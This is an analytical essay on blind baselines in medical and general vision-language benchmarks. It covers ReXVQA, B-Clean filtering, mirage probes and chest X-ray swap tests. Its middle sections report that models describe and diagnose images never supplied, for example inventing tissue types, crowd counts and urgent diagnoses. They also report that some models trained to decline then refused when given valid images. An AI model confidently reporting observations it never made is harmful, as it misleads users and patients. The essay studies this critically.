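*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four American health systems. GPT-4o, which never received the X-rays, turned each radiologist's report into bullet points and then into questions, options and explanations. Software checked the format and removed near-duplicates, and radiologists reviewed samples, but none of the checks described in the paper tested whether a model could answer without the X-ray.

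Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out private test, it outscored all the multimodal models in the comparison and beat the average human reader by more than 10 points.

The human readers were three radiology residents (doctors in training), who answered questions about 200 randomly chosen cases. They scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%, an average of 70.9%. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, scored 83.8% on the same cases, and Pal and colleagues described this as the first time AI had consistently surpassed experts at interpreting chest X-rays. The blind model's lead puts it above about 81%, so a system can beat the residents on this test without using the X-rays.

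The result is much weaker evidence about the multimodal models. The blind model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and the residents had not. VQA's question-only network had beaten people for a similar reason. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, wrote of the blind model's top rank that "you know something is deeply wrong". That is true of the test, but a text-only model's score can't show whether MedGemma uses the X-rays. Training one multimodal model on the questions with their X-rays and another without them would show how much the X-rays add.

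The blind score probably comes from the wording of the questions and options, and from how common each finding is. The training and test questions come from different X-ray studies, so the model could not have combined clues from several questions about the same study. Qwen2.5 also came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it probably had not memorised the answers.

Questions about absent findings, which make up 38% of the private test, may be especially easy to guess. Radiologists routinely write that there is no pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) but rarely that there is no broken collarbone. If a question asked which finding is absent and the options were a pneumothorax, a broken collarbone, an enlarged heart and a pacemaker, "pneumothorax" would be a good guess.

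Such questions can also have several right answers, because findings that a report doesn't mention are usually absent too. In a first review of 120 questions, Pal and colleagues found that 10.8% had more than one valid answer. A blind model can learn which valid answer GPT-4o tends to mark as correct, but a doctor can't work that out from the X-ray. After Pal and colleagues revised the prompts, a later study of 300 questions found only two errors, so ambiguity probably explains little of the residents' scores.

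Several general-purpose models scored much higher on absent findings than on present ones. Eagle2 scored 86.3% on absent findings and 53.8% on present ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 85.7% and 62.2%. This gap is consistent with guessing from the text, but a bias toward calling X-rays normal would also produce it.

The text-only model's explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Asadi and colleagues describe the reference explanations as human-written, but GPT-4o generated them, and a text-only model can learn to imitate GPT-4o's prose without an X-ray.

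Other radiology questions seem harder to answer without images. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about CT and MRI scans, models that weren't given the scans scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions, the same as random guessing, and 2% to 10% on free-form questions. Training a model on these questions without the scans, as Asadi and colleagues did with ReXVQA, would be a stricter test.

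### Describing images that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", in 20 categories and sent them to models without the images. They call a response a mirage if it describes an image without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging that the image is missing. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Lesson slides from the University of Virginia give mirage rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1.

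The invented details were often specific. For a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd.

When the researchers told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as many evaluations do, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Models produced fewer mirages in chat apps than through developer interfaces, but adding a line to the prompt saying there was one attachment removed most of this difference.

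The rates may be slightly too high because GPT-5, which judged the responses, counted every response as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or showed any sign of uncertainty. It therefore counted even responses that gave general information without describing an image.

Later studies found similar mirage rates in other models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples and found rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports rates of 45% to 88% when ten models received a blank image or the wrong one. Further training lowered these rates to between 3% and 18%, but the models then sometimes refused to answer when they had the right image. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan.

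Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, such as a heart tracing or a photograph of a mole, without supplying the images. They repeated each request 200 times. The model named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result, and some, such as heart attacks and melanoma, would need urgent treatment. The prompt may explain part of this, because it included a statement that an image was attached and a request for a "final diagnosis", which people mostly make when they suspect a problem. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could still receive an alarming diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

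### How much accuracy remains on six benchmarks

A mirage rate measures how often a model invents an image. Asadi and colleagues also measured accuracy by running four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks are medical. VQA-RAD has yes/no questions about radiology images, MicroVQA covers microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level questions with clinical images. The others are MMMU-Pro and two video benchmarks, Video-MME and Video-MMMU.

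The 70% to 80% of accuracy that the models kept without images is a simple ratio, not corrected for chance, averaged over all six. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. For three models and three benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions were answered correctly without images, so those results can be corrected for chance.

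| Benchmark | Model | Full input | Blind | Plain ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
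| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

Chance accuracy is 20% on the two medical benchmarks, whose questions have five options. Asadi and colleagues describe the MMMU-Pro questions as having four options, so chance there is 25%. If they used the standard ten-option version, the corrected ratios for MMMU-Pro would be between 47% and 67%.

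Correcting for chance lowers the average of the nine ratios from 63% to 47%. The models kept nearly half of their above-chance accuracy without images, even on MMMU-Pro, whose builders had already used blind models to filter its questions. The correction would change little for the benchmark with a ratio of 99%. For example, if a model scored 70% on a yes/no test with images and 69.3% without, the corrected ratio would be about 97%.

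By Asadi and colleagues' own counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without the images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without the images and gained 39.9 points. These results are inconsistent with their statement that every model's accuracy without the images was higher than its gain from them.

Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest full-input score and the lowest blind score on all three benchmarks. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* suggests that better language ability makes the problem worse, because newer versions of some models had higher mirage rates. The newer of the two Gemini models had lower blind scores, which is evidence against this unless it refused to answer more often.

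The Decoder also reports that the images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of performance. This doesn't follow, because a model may use the image even for questions it could have answered without it.

The ratios for the video benchmarks depend on how many frames the models received. Asadi and colleagues supplied at most 50 per video, and GPT-6 Astra's results on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* had improved considerably with more frames. Too few frames lower the full-input score, which raises the ratio even though the questions are no easier to guess. Video-MMMU has another weakness. It tests whether models can learn from professional videos, but a model that already has the knowledge doesn't need the videos.

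### Removing the image with and without a warning

For these blind scores, Asadi and colleagues removed the images without telling the model. They still instructed it to answer "based on the provided medical image", or used similar wording, and to choose exactly one option.

GPT-5.1 scored lower on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro when its prompt also stated that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this added text in 23 subject categories, better with it in 5, and equally well in 2. If the added text made no difference and the categories were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,000 comparisons.

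Asadi and colleagues' explanation is that a warned model reasons cautiously from obvious clues, while an unwarned one behaves as if it had an image and somehow picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark.

A simpler explanation is that the warning made GPT-5.1 refuse or hedge more often, and that the scoring counted these replies as wrong. The added instruction to guess "based on your knowledge" may also have discouraged the model from comparing the options for clues, and the request for a written reason could have changed the format of its answers. Counting the refusals in each condition and comparing accuracy on the questions answered in both would help separate these explanations. The experiment covered only one model.

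Asadi and colleagues note that the builders of MicroVQA had used explicit guessing to find questions that didn't need the image. If models score higher when they aren't warned that the image is missing, this kind of check will miss some questions they can answer without it.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, examined the internal workings of two open models to study how mirages arise. They argue that models sometimes answer from patterns in the text and sometimes form an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. Removing clues from the questions would help only with the first problem.

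The researchers reworded each question four times and collected answers with and without the image. They labeled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as normal if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two kinds of answer using the model's internal activity while it had the image.

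The most successful probe compared a mirage-like answer with a normal answer to another version of the same question. On VQA-RAD, it correctly identified the mirage-like answer in 97% of pairs for one model and 96% for the other. On MedXpertQA-MM, where the text gives more information, it was right for 71% and 76% of pairs. Probes given one answer at a time did much worse, and the linear version was between 57% and 75% accurate.

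These results show that the two kinds of answer differ inside the model, but they are weaker evidence that it invents images. A model that reads a scan correctly may give the same answer it gave without the image, and that answer would then be mislabeled as mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to future work.

### Dropping every question that any model guessed

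Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. It tests each candidate model on the whole benchmark without images, removes every question that at least one model answered correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. They tried it on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, with GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models as the candidates.

This rule removes many questions by luck. If a question has m options and n models guess independently, the probability that at least one of them is right is

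1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ

With three models, this is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, for four options and 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, for five.

| Benchmark | Questions | Kept | Removed | Removed if all three models guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0% | 49% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3% | 58% |

B-Clean removed considerably more questions than it would have if the models had only guessed, so the models did have useful information. But it would remove about half the questions even from a benchmark with no clues, and more if models were added. With ten models guessing at random, it would remove 94% of four-option questions.

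If the three models' correct blind answers on MicroVQA were independent of one another, about 219 questions would survive, close to the actual 240, so there is little sign of a common group of questions that all three could answer blind. On MMMU-Pro, independence would leave about 252 questions, but 428 survived, so the models' correct answers overlapped much more.

Other filters lose fewer questions to lucky guesses. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) applies a blind filter to QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles, and drops a question only if two of three models answer it correctly without the article. Guessing alone would remove 15.6% of the questions under this rule, but the filter removed 49.7%, so lucky guesses can't explain most of the removals. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question only when the models' average blind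 score on it is at least two thirds.

No filter of this kind guarantees that a new model will fail the remaining questions without the images. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) filtered legal questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% of them correctly from the options alone. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% of the same questions correctly. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

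The models' scores with images, after cleaning, were as follows.

| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.4% | 41.1% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.1% | 39.1% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.2% | 52.3% | 72.8% |

The MMMU-Pro scores are good evidence that the models use images, since all three had failed these questions without images. Repeating the image-free test on the same questions would show how many of the correct answers come from a second chance to guess.

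On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing. It answered 37 of the 240 questions correctly, when a random guesser would average 48 and would do this badly about one time in 20. Bad luck is therefore possible, but the selection of the questions could also produce such a score. On every remaining question, GPT-5.1 had failed to give the right answer without the image, often perhaps because the text pointed to a wrong option. If it repeats that wrong answer on a share s of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest, its accuracy is

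0.2 × (1 − s)

This equals 15.4% when s is 23%. The model could therefore get this score by repeating its blind answer on 23% of the questions, even if the images didn't help it on the others. If the images sometimes helped, s would have to be larger.

Errors in the answer key would have the same effect. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer with and without the image is marked wrong both times, and the question stays in the cleaned set. In MMGist, more than a quarter of the questions that every model had failed turned out to be defective, so cleaned sets need to be checked by hand.

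B-Clean also discards evidence that a model uses the images. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 661 of the 802 removed MicroVQA questions correctly with images and 335 without. It was therefore wrong without the image and right with it on at least 320 questions, which B-Clean removed because another model had answered them correctly without the image.

Asadi and colleagues point out that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping places on both. After cleaning, the two models were 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro (about five questions) and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM (about ten). Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks.

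### Swapping and covering chest X-rays

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, changed the X-rays while keeping the questions the same. They tested eight open systems on 2,548 yes/no questions, most of them about whether a particular finding was present. Two of the systems were language models given only the text, and a third was a classifier given only the X-ray and trained to detect each finding separately.

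The main test replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, who had either the same label for the finding, which left the correct answer unchanged, or the opposite label, which changed it. A perfect reader would change none of its answers after the same-label swaps and all of them after the opposite-label swaps.

| System | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
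|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often in both conditions, so its answers did not depend on the finding. The other four clearly used the X-rays, but kept roughly 40% to 50% of their originally correct answers when those answers had become wrong. They may have misread the X-rays in those cases rather than ignored them, since the image-only classifier also kept about 40% and can't have relied on the wording of the question. The replacement X-rays also differed in other ways, such as medical devices, which a system might use as clues to the finding. All the systems fell into the same groups on a second collection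 of X-rays from another hospital.

Lotfinia and colleagues also show that the score after removing an image is hard to interpret, because it depends heavily on a system's default answer and how often that answer is right. When they replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal systems that used images answered "no" every time they answered a question about a finding. Their accuracy was therefore the share of these questions whose correct answer was "no". With no image at all, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of them, while Qwen3-VL-32B still gave 64% of its original correct answers.

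To test whether the systems relied on the relevant part of the image, the researchers blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three multimodal systems that used images. Blacking out an equally large area in a corner changed only 3% to 10%. The marked area therefore mattered, but most correct answers stayed the same without it.

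Two radiologists answered the same kind of question with the marked area hidden. One changed 38% of their correct answers and the other changed 13%. One of them judged that only half of the 100 marked areas covered the main location of the finding. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that a system was guessing, because the system may have used evidence elsewhere in the X-ray.

Accuracy depended strongly on how often the correct answer was "yes". On 452 questions where the finding was always present, a text-only version of MedGemma nearly always answered "yes" and so scored 91.8%, higher than any of the multimodal systems that used the X-ray. It scored 46.4% on questions where the finding was present about half the time.

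Comparisons with radiologists changed in the same way. On 80 cases in which the finding was always present, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering "yes", while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. On 200 cases with equal numbers of present and absent findings, two of these radiologists scored 82% and 86%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. The radiologists saw the X-rays at a higher resolution, which may account for some of their lead.
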